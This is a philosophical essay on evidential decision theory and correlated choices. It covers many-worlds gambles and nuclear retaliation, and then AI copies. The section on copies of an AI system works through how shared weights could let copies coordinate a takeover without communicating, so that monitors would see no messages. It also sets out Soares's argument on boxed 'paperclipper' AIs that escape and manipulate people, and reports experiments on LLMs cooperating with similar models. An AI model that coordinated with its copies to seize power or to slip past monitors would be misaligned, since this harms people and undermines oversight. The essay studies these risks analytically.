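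Some people will refuse the gamble for any finite number of worlds. Suppose each additional unit of value gives someone half as much utility as the unit before. For this person, a single gamble falls short of the maximum possible utility by 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.25 = 0.6175, and refusing falls short by 0.5. With n worlds, the shortfalls are 0.6175^n and 0.5^n, so refusing is better for every finite n.

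Wilkinson thinks even she must gamble if there are infinitely many worlds. Gambling is then certain to turn out better, by a method much like comparing ever larger regions, and nobody with a sensible attitude to risk prefers an option that is certain to be worse. He argues that she needn't be sure the universe is infinite, because only an extreme attitude to risk would let her turn down a substantial chance of an infinite gain to avoid a finite loss.

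His argument assumes that value adds up across worlds and that distance doesn't reduce it. It also assumes that her choice is still evidence once she knows her own desires. He replies to the tickle defence that similar agents also respond to their desires in similar ways, and she finds out how she responds to hers only when she chooses. The remaining correlation may be very small, as the case of the two hawkish leaders showed. With enough worlds this makes no difference, because the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of worlds, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number if outcomes are independent.

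The gamble becomes less attractive if agents keep accepting it. After ten rounds, each world has a 0.51^10 chance of having survived, or about one in 840, so around twelve of the 10,000 worlds remain, each worth 1,024. The expected total has risen to about 12,190, but so few worlds survive that there is now a 25% chance that the actual total is below 10,000. Starting with many worlds therefore gives less protection as agents go on gambling, though someone who maximises expected value would never stop.

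### When the outcomes are correlated too

So far only the choices have been correlated. If the outcomes are correlated as well, adding worlds reduces the risk by much less. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two worlds' gambles. The average result then varies as much as it would with this number of independent worlds:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 10,000 worlds, the mean is always 10,200, but the spread depends heavily on ρ:

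| Correlation between outcomes (ρ) | Standard deviation of the total | Equivalent number of independent worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,005 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 3,164 | 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

The equivalent number of independent worlds never rises above 1/ρ, however many worlds are added. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is ten. The agent with square-root utility needed about fourteen, so she would refuse. If ρ is 1, either every world doubles in value (a 51% chance) or every world is destroyed (a 49% chance), so she has as much reason to refuse as if only her own world were at stake.

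Wilkinson answers that his argument still holds if the correlation between outcomes approaches zero as worlds get farther apart, which he thinks is highly plausible. This is plausible for outcomes that depend on local luck, such as the weather on the day of a battle, but much less so for an outcome that depends on a law of nature. Suppose an experiment will either provide limitless energy or destroy the planet, and the 51% expresses the agent's uncertainty about physics. If the same laws hold everywhere, the experiment will succeed in every world or fail in every world.

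An agent who is 51% confident in an argument for a catastrophic act is in much the same position. If the argument is mistaken, it is mistaken for everyone who relies on it in the same circumstances. She therefore can't treat the other worlds as independent trials, and a risk-averse evidentialist can still refuse to carry out the act.

### Revenge after a nuclear attack

Suppose the head of government decided not to strike first, but her rival has launched anyway. She can still retaliate. That would kill many millions of innocent people and save nobody, because the threat of retaliation has already failed to deter the attack.

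Let peace be worth 0 to her, an attack without retaliation −100, and an attack with retaliation −150. Suppose that before the attack, her rival was a good judge of what she would do. He would attack with a probability of 10% if he expected no retaliation and 1% if he expected it. Her two possible policies were then worth:

Retaliating if he attacks: 0.01 × (−150) = −1.5

Never retaliating: 0.1 × (−100) = −10

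Retaliation was the better policy, but now that he has attacked, carrying it out would make things worse by 50.

Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* examines a nation that can prevent an attack only by truly intending to retaliate, since leaks or spies would expose a bluff. Kavka argues that forming the intention would be right, because it would very probably prevent the attack and so lead to no killing. Yet retaliating would be wrong, and might even destroy the human race. This contradicts a principle that philosophers had rarely bothered to state, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong.

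Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good leader could not form the intention. She knows that after an attack she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and she can't rationally intend to act against reasons she accepts as conclusive. A vengeful leader could easily form the intention. So in some situations, a good and rational person can't do the right thing, although some other people can.

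David Gauthier reached a different conclusion in 1984. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier thought an act could be rational even if it made things worse by the agent's own standards, provided it carried out an intention that had been worth adopting. On his view, if it was rational to intend retaliation, it is rational to retaliate. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) makes a similar claim about permissibility, holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Kavka and Lewis, by contrast, treat making a threat and carrying it out as separate questions.

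Mark Vorobej objected that the best disposition to have before an attack is to retaliate, but the best one to have afterwards is not to. By Gauthier's own standard, the head of government should therefore change her disposition once her rival has attacked. If she can foresee this, she can't rationally intend to retaliate in the first place. MacIntosh finds this objection very compelling. He instead defends retaliation by arguing that a rational leader should come to want to retaliate, because having that desire serves her present aims. But this gives someone who still wants only to minimise harm no reason to retaliate. Gauthier later changed his view, and *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) supports keeping assurances but not carrying out failed threats.

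The three approaches to decision theory differ mainly over what she should do once she knows that her rival has attacked:

| | Before an attack | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Set up automatic retaliation if she can | Don't retaliate |
| EDT | Set up automatic retaliation if she can | Don't retaliate, unless distant correlated leaders change the sum |
| Updateless choice | Adopt the better policy, with or without a machine to enforce it | Carry out that policy |

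Updateless choice gives Gauthier's original verdict and avoids Vorobej's objection, because the agent keeps to the policy that looked best before the attack. But Vorobej would ask why the agent should ignore what she now knows. The usual answer is that leaders who can be trusted to ignore it face fewer attacks. That is true on these numbers, but a causal theorist can reply, as Lewis did to one-boxers, that the rivals are rewarding irrationality.

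Updateless choice does not always favour retaliation either. If retaliation risked human extinction, making the total loss 10,000 instead of 150, the policy of retaliating would be worth −100, ten times worse than never retaliating. With the original payoffs, the policy would also be worse than never retaliating if it carried more than a 5.7% chance of a false alarm causing a mistaken launch, with a loss of 150.

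The policy also has to affect what the rival expects. If he looks only at published doctrine and the number of her missiles, what she would really do doesn't influence him, and she can deter him just as well by bluffing. In *Devil's Bargains*, Lewis mentions other ways to deter without a conditional intention to retaliate, such as making a rival fear uncontrolled rage or leaving him uncertain.

### Evidence from leaders elsewhere

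Leslie devotes the last chapter of *The End of the World* to the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear revenge. His earlier account of quasi-causation suggests one way to connect them. A predictor might run a fast computer model of a person to see what she will choose. Leslie says that when she later makes the choice, she quasi-causes the model to have already made the same choice, and so to have affected what the predictor did. A rival who forecasts a leader's response to an attack by studying a good enough model of her would be such a predictor. Her readiness to retaliate is evidence that he foresaw it and held back, but only until she learns that he has attacked.

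It can still be evidence about other leaders. Suppose that on distant planets 1,000 leaders have the same kind of deterrent and the same kind of rival. Each is one percentage point more likely to be someone who would retaliate if the head of government retaliates. By the figures above, having such a leader is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 on average, which already allows for the cases where deterrence fails. If she cares about those planets, retaliating compares with refraining as follows under EDT:

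−50 + 1,000 × 0.01 × 8.5 = 35

Even an evidentialist who takes full account of the attack could have a reason to retaliate. Her revenge deters nobody, but it is evidence that distant leaders like her would also retaliate, that their rivals can tell, and that fewer of those rivals therefore attack. If there are at least 589 such leaders, the expected benefit of fewer attacks outweighs the harm she does. If she gave EDT only a 1% chance of being correct and hedged as MacAskill and colleagues recommend, it would take about 59,000 leaders.

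This reason disappears if the distant rivals can't tell which leaders would retaliate. Suppose they attack 5% of the time whatever they expect. A leader's readiness to retaliate then causes an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and the head of government's revenge is worth −50 − 1,000 × 0.01 × 2.5 = −75. The correlation is now a further reason to refrain.

The value of retaliating also depends on which leaders her choice is evidence about. Those most like her are leaders whose rivals have already attacked, since they know what she knows and retaliating would be just as pointless for them. If her choice were evidence only about 1,000 of them, retaliating would be worth −50 − 1,000 × 0.01 × 50 = −550. The benefit counts in favour of retaliating only if her choice is also evidence about what leaders still at peace would do after an attack. If she had firmly intended to retaliate all along, she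 already has much of that evidence, and her final choice adds only evidence about whether such leaders carry out their intentions when doing so no longer helps.

Finally, her revenge may be evidence about the attackers as well as the leaders they threaten, just as Leslie's vote was evidence about Republicans as well as Democrats. If she retaliates because she is willing to kill millions of innocent people when a policy requires it, some of the distant rivals may share that willingness, and their policies may require a first strike. Suppose there are 1,000 such rivals and each attack means a loss of 100. If learning that she retaliates raises the probability that each one attacks by 0.035 percentage points, the expected loss is 35, which cancels the whole gain.

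## Copies of an AI system and the decision to seize power

AI developers routinely make exact copies of their systems. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets through training. The developer can then run the same weights on thousands of machines at once, with each copy answering a different user or working on a different task. If one copy considers seizing power, it has better reason than any head of government, who has no exact copy, to think that others like it will reach the same conclusion.

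### What copies share and what separates them

Two copies of an AI system with the same weights and the same input produce the same output if nothing in the process is random. Such copies are as close as real agents can come to the psychological twins in the thought experiments.

Copies in ordinary use are less alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that an exact copy of an AI agent would need the same underlying model, quantization (the numerical precision of the weights), surrounding software and instructions. Copies may also face different situations. One may be handling refunds for an airline while another runs experiments in a laboratory and comes across an unguarded password. If the second copy uses the password to escape its developer's control, that is evidence about what other copies would do if they found one, but hardly evidence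 about what the airline copy will do, since it has no such decision to make.

Chance also separates them. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random, so two copies with identical instructions can follow different lines of thought and make different choices. Suppose a model acts with probability q in a certain situation. A copy that knew q exactly would learn nothing about the others from its own choice, just as one toss of a coin of known bias is no evidence about the next. If it is unsure of q, the evidential weight of its choice is:

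δ = Var(q) / (m(1 − m))

Here m is the average of the values q might have, and Var(q) is their variance, which measures how uncertain the copy is about q. If the copy thinks q is equally likely to be 99% or 1%, δ is 0.96, but if it thinks q is equally likely to be 60% or 40%, δ is only 0.04. If it considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, δ is 1/3, the same as for the agent who knew nothing about how often strangers cooperate. Having the same weights therefore doesn't guarantee a strong correlation, because each copy's choice may be close to a coin toss.

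*Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending it the same message and to look for the best response to all of them, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic also warns that Claude's errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations", and gives this as one reason for Claude to be wary of drastic action on its own judgement.

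A copy can accept this advice without accepting EDT. Suppose 1,000 people send the same message, and answering would give 999 of them 1 unit of benefit each but let the other do 5,000 units of harm. A policy of answering all of them is worth 999 − 5,000 = −4,001, and a single reply to an unknown sender has an expected value of about −4, so Claude should refuse either way. Considering all the copies changes the decision only if the effects of their choices aren't additive, or if the copies have different goals.

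### Whether correlation restrains copies or helps them

Copies of one model probably share whatever aims their training gave them. If seizing power would serve those aims, the general formula for correlated choices implies that the correlation between the copies' choices gives them no reason to refrain.

Correlation between the copies' choices may even make the attempt feasible. Suppose a takeover needs ten copies to act at the same moment, and they can't communicate. Each of the other nine is 50% likely to act. If they choose independently, the chance that all nine act is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%, and a copy that cares about success would be foolish to try. Now suppose the copy thinks the model is equally likely to act 99% of the time or 1% of the time in this situation. Each of the others is still 50% likely to act, but if this copy acts, the chance that all nine join it is about 90%.

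CDT offers little protection here. As in Wolf's dilemma, a causal reasoner can still consider how similar the others are to one another. A copy that follows CDT therefore estimates a 46% chance that the other nine will all act, which may be enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Monitors who watch for messages between copies would find none, since the copies don't need to send any.

Kundu and colleagues describe this kind of coordination as a similarity equilibrium. Each player follows the same plan, and a player who considers departing from it expects each of the others to depart in the same way with probability b. The plan is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by departing. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player assumes that the others will stick to the plan. When b is 1, the players are exact copies, and the only equilibria are the plans that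 are best for all of them when everyone follows the same one.

"Best" here means best for the players. If the copies would all gain from a takeover at everyone else's expense, the theory has them carry it out. With n players, an equilibrium can fall short of the best common plan by at most this fraction of the range between a player's best and worst payoffs:

1 − b^(n − 1)

If b is 0.99, the limit is 1% for two copies but 63% for a hundred. If a plot needs many copies, small differences between them could therefore matter a great deal.

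The number of copies may be misleading as a safeguard, because copies of one model may not choose independently. Anthropic observes that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse. If a coup needs a hundred soldiers, and each would independently obey with a probability of 90%, the chance that they all obey is about 1 in 38,000. If a hundred copies of one model replace the soldiers and always choose alike, the chance is 90%. But if the model reliably refuses, all hundred copies will refuse.

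Correlation counts against the harmful act in two cases. In one, the copies take their aims from the people they work for. If twenty rival governments each tell a copy to seize control of the world, a copy that cares only about its own government's success should treat its own obedience as evidence that the other nineteen will obey too and compete with it. It then has the same reason to refrain as the players in the Platonia dilemma, who all lose the prize if they all send telegrams. This reason disappears if the copies would rather pursue a common aim of their own.

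The other case involves well-meaning copies that make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that they should override their instructions to prevent a disaster, and human staff can reverse up to 50 such interventions a day. If the copies err independently, about ten will intervene and staff can reverse the interventions. If they share the same errors, there is a 99% chance that none will intervene and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. A well-meaning copy should take its own intervention as evidence that others are intervening too, perhaps more than staff can reverse, even if its intervention would do little harm alone.

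So correlation can restrain a copy that cares about people, but it is more likely to help one that doesn't. Kundu and colleagues warn more mildly that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and that widespread similarity may make many systems fail together, for example in financial markets. Anthropic asks Claude not to join "other copies of Claude" in unsafe behaviour, whatever the copies might gain by it.

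### Soares's argument that there would be no mercy

An AI might also have aims unrelated to human welfare. The usual example is a "paperclipper", whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Some people hope that even this AI would leave humans a few stars, because it would follow a sophisticated decision theory and such theories recommend cooperation.

Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that this hope rests on a misunderstanding of what he calls logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT. An agent who follows one would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if whoever filled them hadn't tried to predict her choice, and she would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. A paperclipper cooperates only when it expects to get more paperclips that way.

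Humans might seem to have something to offer. Suppose they have the AI locked in a box and will release it if it agrees to leave them a share s of the universe. They release it with probability r if it is the kind that would keep its promise, and with probability t if it is the kind that would break it. If the AI values paperclips in proportion to their number, keeping the promise is better for it only if:

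r(1 − s) > t

An AI has reason to keep a promise to give humans half the universe only if they are more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. Soares imagines someone who looks over the AI, thinks there is a 50% chance that it would hand over half, and decides that an expected quarter of the universe is better than nothing. She would have released a treacherous AI that looked the same, so the two release probabilities, t and r, are equal, and the AI has no reason to hand over anything.

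Both an honest AI and a treacherous one would want humans to believe it was honest, and the treacherous one could hide its intentions in parts of its mind that humans don't understand. Soares thinks anyone who could reliably tell the two apart could probably build an AI with good aims and wouldn't need the bargain. The humans would also have to specify what they wanted done with their half in terms the AI couldn't misread. Soares considers even this scenario too optimistic, because he expects a superintelligent AI to escape by manipulating people long before anyone had inspected it so closely.

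The bargain also relies on updateless choice, because an AI that follows EDT and has no one else to consider should break its promise once it is free. Similarly, a leader who only wants to minimise harm shouldn't retaliate after deterrence has failed.

### Simulations, distant buyers and a small share

One reply to Soares is that the AI could never be sure it had really escaped. It might be in a simulation run by people who want to see how it treats humans and will reward it for mercy. Soares sees no reason to expect simulators to reward mercy instead of, say, the AI's skill in pursuing its own goals. He also thinks the AI could tell the real world from a simulation, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation run by humans, and because a stock market's reaction to the AI's trades, for example, would be very hard to fake.

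Humans could instead promise that, if the AI spares them, they will later run many simulations of it and reward the merciful copies with paperclips. Soares answers that the AI gets one universe's worth of paperclips if it takes everything, but only 0.51 if it hands over half and humans use 1% of the universe to reward it. The number of simulated copies makes no difference to an AI that cares about real paperclips and not about its own experiences. This answer is convincing as long as the reward comes out of what the AI gives humans, because humans could make sparing them worthwhile only by returning more than the AI gave up.

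Humans might threaten to make the simulated copies suffer, at least if the AI cares about its own experiences. Soares thinks an AI that follows a logical decision theory would ignore the threat, since agents who give in to threats attract more of them.

Humans who succeeded in building an AI that shares their values could also compensate paperclippers in other worlds for sparing people. Suppose that humans keep control in 10% of worlds and paperclippers take over the other 90%. If every paperclipper spared a millionth of its universe, paperclippers would give up 0.9 millionths of a universe, averaged over all worlds. The successful humans could compensate them by turning slightly more than nine millionths of their own universes into paperclips. This small sacrifice would keep many populations alive, provided each side's choice depends on the other's.

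Soares doubts that anyone would buy. He argues that friendly civilisations can do more good in worlds where a friendly AI is already in charge than in one where they must outbid a paperclipper for every star. They also have many other uses for their resources. This is less convincing if the buyers care about these particular victims, as people whose own world narrowly escaped the same fate might. Soares allows that friendly aliens might one day buy stored scans of human brains from the AI and give those people somewhere to live. But the aliens' kindness, rather than the AI's decision theory, would then have saved them.

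Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, replies that an infinite multiverse contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many hostile AIs, so their bargaining power is equal and each side should get half. This doesn't follow because, as a commenter on the article objects, there may be no well-defined way to divide such an infinity, and a method that does assign weights to the two groups could weight them unequally. Noosphere89 also expects AI systems to improve slowly enough for researchers to learn to read their intentions. That would help with the bargain over the box, but Soares can reply that people with this skill should use it to build a better AI.

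A much smaller request may be more promising. By the inequality above, the smaller the share humans ask for, the less their decision has to depend on whether the AI is honest. For a single star system, Soares estimates that the AI must be sure to within about one part in 40 billion trillion that humans would have released it anyway, which takes about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence. He guesses that a superintelligence could be that sure if it devoted a star's worth of resources to studying humans.

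The weakest part of Soares's argument is its confidence about what other minds would have done. Few claims of that kind deserve such confidence, and even a tiny doubt could justify sparing a star. The case for sparing it is also stronger if the AI's aims have diminishing returns, so that the last star is worth almost nothing to it. Soares concedes that small shares are easier to get and that his numbers may be wrong. He still expects the AI to leave nothing, and he warns that even if it did leave humans a share, it might not understand what they would want from it.

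### Whether human choices are like an AI's

Lukas Finnveden has asked whether human choices are analogous to AI choices. The answer matters for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) because humans who control their world and AIs that control theirs could each set something aside for the other's values. If a human's generosity were evidence that distant AIs are generous, EDT would give her a reason to be good to AI systems with alien aims.

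The two decisions do have a similar form, since each side has all the power in its own world and would lose a little by sharing it. A language model also learns to reason largely from human writing, so it may weigh such a decision somewhat as a person would.

But an AI that has taken over a planet can study its inhabitants' history and perhaps scan their brains. By the time it decides whether to spare them, it may know so much about how humans choose that its own choice adds nothing to its estimate of what humans elsewhere are doing. A human who realises that the AI will get no such evidence from its choice should expect it to keep everything whatever she does, even though she knows far less about the AI and her choice might therefore seem to be better evidence. Her generosity would be a sign of the AI's only if both were following policies they had reason to adopt before they learned so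 much.

### How language models play against similar models

Researchers can test how current models reason about these problems. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld's group was the first to find that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably, and Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

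Kundu and colleagues then had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten decisions at each level.

| Model | What it did as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
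| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80% similarity (70% of the time), then fell back to never cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected, even at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every level, and cooperated slightly more as similarity rose |

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The models' written reasoning suggests that most of those that changed their choices were trying to do well for themselves. The reasoning rarely showed concern for both players' welfare. Superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the answers. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal theorist, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence.

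Many of the others treated the score as the probability that the other player would match their choice, and usually assumed that a player who didn't match would defect. These assumptions put the threshold for cooperating below the one derived earlier for human players, because a defector can't expect the other player to cooperate. With the payoffs Kundu and colleagues used, their theory makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium once similarity exceeds 50%.

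Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether it was the same model. Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation based on similarity became very difficult with more than two players. If the same holds for harmful plans, a plot that needs hundreds of copies would be harder to coordinate than two-player tests suggest.

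### From an answer in a test to an act

These results don't show that the models would act on EDT when something real was at stake. In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the similarity score came from. In some games it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which is no evidence about how anyone plays a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the score was noise, but when it reached 100%, one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. Models that cooperate because coin tosses matched are responding partly to the word "similarity" rather than to evidence.

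The models also misjudged how similar they were to other models. After reading another model's answers and reasoning on a very difficult academic exam, they rated that model as highly similar to themselves, although the two models' answers often differed. A model that relied on such ratings could wrongly predict that other models would join its plan, or that they would show restraint.

Small changes in wording also affected the choices. In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating at the highest similarity scores, but when the instructions named a source for the score, it cooperated at high rates at scores of 60% and above. If its choice in a simple game depends on such details, its answers about Newcomb's problem are a poor guide to what it would do if it controlled a power grid. Most of the nine models were not their developers' strongest, and Kundu and colleagues expect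 that future models may examine the source of a similarity score more critically.

Testing a model's decision theory might not predict whether it would join its copies in seizing power, even if the model always acted on that theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT 5.4 mini defects even against a player it believes to be completely similar. But copies that share an aim have no conflict of interest over a takeover that would serve it. A model that reasons as GPT 5.4 mini does could therefore defect against its copy for a few points in a game and still join it in seizing power.

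## Evidential restraint compared with moral rules

Correlation may give no reason for restraint to an AI system whose copies share its aims, or to a leader with more allies than opponents. Moral rules against killing don't usually depend on who else is deciding. Some of these rules still resemble evidential restraint, because they also involve considering what would happen if everyone did the same.

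### A scientist with a pathogen

A scientist has a pathogen that would kill 10 million people. She believes the outbreak would frighten governments into taking precautions against a later plague, which would otherwise kill 20 million. Fifty scientists elsewhere have similar pathogens and have forecast other disasters that they could prevent in the same way. Ten of them have tested their forecasts carefully, as she has, and each of their releases would save a net 10 million lives. The other forty have been careless, and each of their releases would cause a net loss of 15 million lives.

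She would have gone ahead without the test, so her choice is evidence about all fifty, with a δ of 0.1 for each. In millions of lives, EDT compares releasing the pathogen with refraining as follows:

10 + 10 × 0.1 × 10 − 40 × 0.1 × 15 = −40

She should refrain, though if δ were below 0.02 she should release it.

The worry about setting a precedent is different because it concerns what her act would cause. *Naive Consequentialism as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* gives the familiar example of a doctor who kills a patient for organs and so damages everyone's trust in medicine. A release might inspire imitators. It might also lead governments to shut the other laboratories, which would prevent later releases, even though it was evidence that other scientists were releasing pathogens that same day. If the scientist could pass the outbreak off as natural, she would set no precedent, but her release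 would still be evidence about what the others were doing. Voting can also matter in both ways. Leslie notes that a slightly larger majority may attract a few more voters next time, since people like to back the party they expect to win. That effect is causal and has nothing to do with how many similar people are voting today.

Kant held that people should act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that they could will as a universal law. Christine Korsgaard distinguishes logical, teleological and practical readings of the contradiction that a bad maxim is supposed to produce. *Kantian Free Riding* (Wieland 2024) presents the practical reading as a test. The agent states her purpose and her means, imagines everyone with that purpose using those means, and asks whether she could still achieve her purpose. Someone who wants to get money by falsely promising to repay it would fail, because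 in that world nobody would believe such promises.

If the scientist's only purpose is to prevent the later plague, her maxim passes, because fifty-one releases would frighten governments even more than one. But Wieland counts all of an agent's interests, including implicit ones, and the scientist presumably wants fewer people to die. If everyone with such a forecast released a pathogen, the releases would kill 490 million more people than they saved, so on this reading her maxim fails. It would fail even if her choice were no evidence about the others' choices, because the test only requires her to imagine that they act as she does.

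Kantians have more trouble ruling out killing than lying. Lying and stealing depend on conventions that would collapse if everyone lied and stole, but killing depends on no such convention. *About the Groundwork* concludes that a universal practice of killing people for some natural object they have would involve no logical or practical contradiction. Kleingeld (2019), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, says that Kantians have come to rely less on universal law or have added other principles because universal law apparently cannot rule out killing for convenience. One such principle forbids treating people merely as means, and the scientist would violate it because her plan works by killing people.

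Korsgaard also noticed that killing from despair can pass the test, since a person who no longer wants anything loses nothing if everyone kills. Wieland reports that she replied that the test isn't really designed for such maxims and that people rarely act on them. Her reply offers little reassurance about catastrophic acts, because one despairing person with a pathogen would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

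The test can also be too strict. Someone who plays tennis on Sunday morning to avoid the crowds couldn't avoid them if everyone did the same, yet she does nothing wrong. An evidential reasoner avoids this problem by asking how many people are likely to turn up given that she does. Wieland's solution is that free riders, unlike the tennis player, ignore what other people prefer. The scientist seems to resemble the free riders, since she would release the pathogen whatever anyone else wanted.

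Rule consequentialists ask which moral code would have the best results if people generally accepted it. The philosopher Brad Hooker thinks this code would prohibit killing but, as Woollard (2022) explains in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, would also include an overriding "prevent disaster clause". The scientist will think the clause covers her, but the code has to work for people who make mistakes. If forty of the fifty-one would misuse permission to kill millions based on a private forecast, the best code won't give that permission, and she should refrain. The same would hold if the other fifty had already decided and she knew what each had done, so that her choice gave her no evidence about theirs. Hooker's critics have also questioned the clause. Woollard discusses whether it is too vague, and *Inconsistency and the Theoretical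 Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* criticizes Hooker for not explaining precisely how it fits the rest of his theory.

The economist John Roemer has a theory of cooperation that is easy to mistake for superrationality. In *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer 2015), each player asks "what action would I most like all of us to take?" If every player gives the same answer, that action is a simple Kantian equilibrium. In symbols, it is an action E* such that, for every player i and every alternative E:

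V_i(E*, ..., E*) ≥ V_i(E, ..., E)

V_i is player i's payoff, and the dots mean that everyone takes the same action. The players needn't care about one another, just as two people may build a house together only because each wants somewhere to live.

They needn't be correlated either. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) contrasts the two justifications: superrational players choose alike because reason leads them to the same answer, while Roemer's players follow a moral principle and often ignore what the others might do. In a prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, Roemer's question therefore favours cooperating even with a complete stranger, where a δ of 1/3 is too low for EDT to agree. (In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, Roemer accepts that his theory selects actions while Kant's principle selects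 maxims, and admits that he had been unclear about whether his approach was rational or moral.)

All fifty-one scientists want fewer deaths, so, given the true figures, each would most prefer that everyone refrain. If some were negative utilitarians who wanted humanity to end, the scientists would disagree about what they wanted everyone to do, and there would be no simple Kantian equilibrium to follow.

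| Approach | What the scientist asks | What could change her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential restraint | What would my releasing it be evidence of? | How similar the others are to her, and what their releases would do |
| Precedent | What would my releasing it lead others to do? | Whether anyone finds out, and how they react |
| Kant's universal law | Could I achieve my purposes if everyone with them did this? | How she describes her purposes |
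| Rule consequentialism | Which code would work best if people accepted it? | How reliably people would use an exception |
| Roemer's theory | What would I most like all of us to do? | Who counts as "us", and whether they want the same outcome |

### Ways out of the comparison

An agent might escape evidential restraint by deciding that she is exceptional. Wieland thinks free riders make an unfair exception of themselves, because they want others to cooperate while they don't. Under EDT, the problem is that the scientist is probably wrong to think she is an exception. If she says that her careful test sets her apart, ten others can say the same. If she says that nobody else is brave enough to act, many of the fifty probably believe that about themselves. She shares the belief that she is exceptional with them, so it doesn't weaken the correlation between their choices. She would need a difference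 that affects her choice and that the others couldn't also claim. Some people do have such a difference, and EDT gives them no reason to hold back on the others' account.

She could also choose a comparison group that gives her the answer she wants. If she counts only the ten careful scientists, releasing the pathogen has an expected gain of 20 million lives instead of an expected loss of 40 million. EDT rules this out, because she must include everyone whose choice hers is evidence about, with probabilities based on all she knows. But her estimates of those probabilities can be biased. If δ is 0.3 for the careful scientists and 0.1 for the careless ones, releasing has an expected loss of 20 million lives, but if δ is 0.05 for the careless ones, it has an expected gain of 10 million. She has no way to measure the difference between 0.05 and 0.1, so her wish to act may determine which estimate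 she uses.

There may not actually be fifty such scientists. If there were only five others, one careful and four careless, releasing would be worth 10 + 1 − 6 = 5, and she should go ahead. Leslie suggests a much larger group when he says that a murderer may resemble millions of others tempted to murder, some living centuries earlier or later. But even if a million people would certainly each kill someone if she released the pathogen, and none would otherwise, those deaths would be far fewer than the 10 million lives she expects to save. The case against releasing would then have to rest on scientists on distant planets, and she can't observe whether she is more like the careful ones or the careless ones.

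The scientist might try to weaken the correlation. DiGiovanni points out that a bargainer who is confident that the other side will give in to a tough demand has an incentive to make her reasoning independent of theirs. The scientist could toss a coin to decide whether to release the pathogen. The result of the toss is not evidence about what anyone else does, but her decision to toss the coin is evidence that others are tossing coins too. If δ is still 0.1, tossing the coin is worth half of −40, or −20, which is better than releasing the pathogen outright but still worse than refraining.

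Evidential restraint is weaker when an agent reasons in an unusual way. If her argument is so strange that nobody else would accept it, her choice is evidence about almost nobody else's, and under EDT she should act on her own estimate of the benefits. The restraint is therefore weakest for cranks, whose estimates are probably the least reliable. An evidentialist can reply that the strangeness of an argument is itself a reason to doubt it, but a causal theorist can doubt it for the same reason.

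### A reason of the wrong kind

The victims' deaths are a sufficient reason for the scientist not to kill 10 million people, and a person who needs another reason seems to have misunderstood that one. Someone who asks why the scientist shouldn't do it doesn't expect an answer about fifty other scientists.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to utilitarianism partly because, as Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) puts it, the theory holds people responsible for things that others do. Leslie thinks people can be responsible for what others do even without having influenced them at all. He sees no very strong reason to regard this as entirely different, morally, from causal responsibility, and he doesn't think that sharing the responsibility reduces it much. In his example of the identical Democrats, none of them could use the others' equal responsibility as an excuse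 for staying at home. On this view, the scientist would be partly responsible for other scientists' releases, even though those scientists had made up their own minds.

An evidentialist can reply that EDT is a theory of how to choose, given what one values, and needn't explain why killing is wrong. The scientist has already included the 10 million deaths in her calculation and decided that the benefits outweigh them. She has talked herself out of the ordinary moral objection, but she might still listen to the evidential one, that her choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose.

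Evidential restraint is a poor substitute for a moral rule, however. If all fifty other scientists had been careful, the correlation would have raised the value of releasing the pathogen to 10 + 50 × 0.1 × 10 = 60, six times its value under CDT, but the objection to killing 10 million people would be just as strong.

### Acting as if everyone knew

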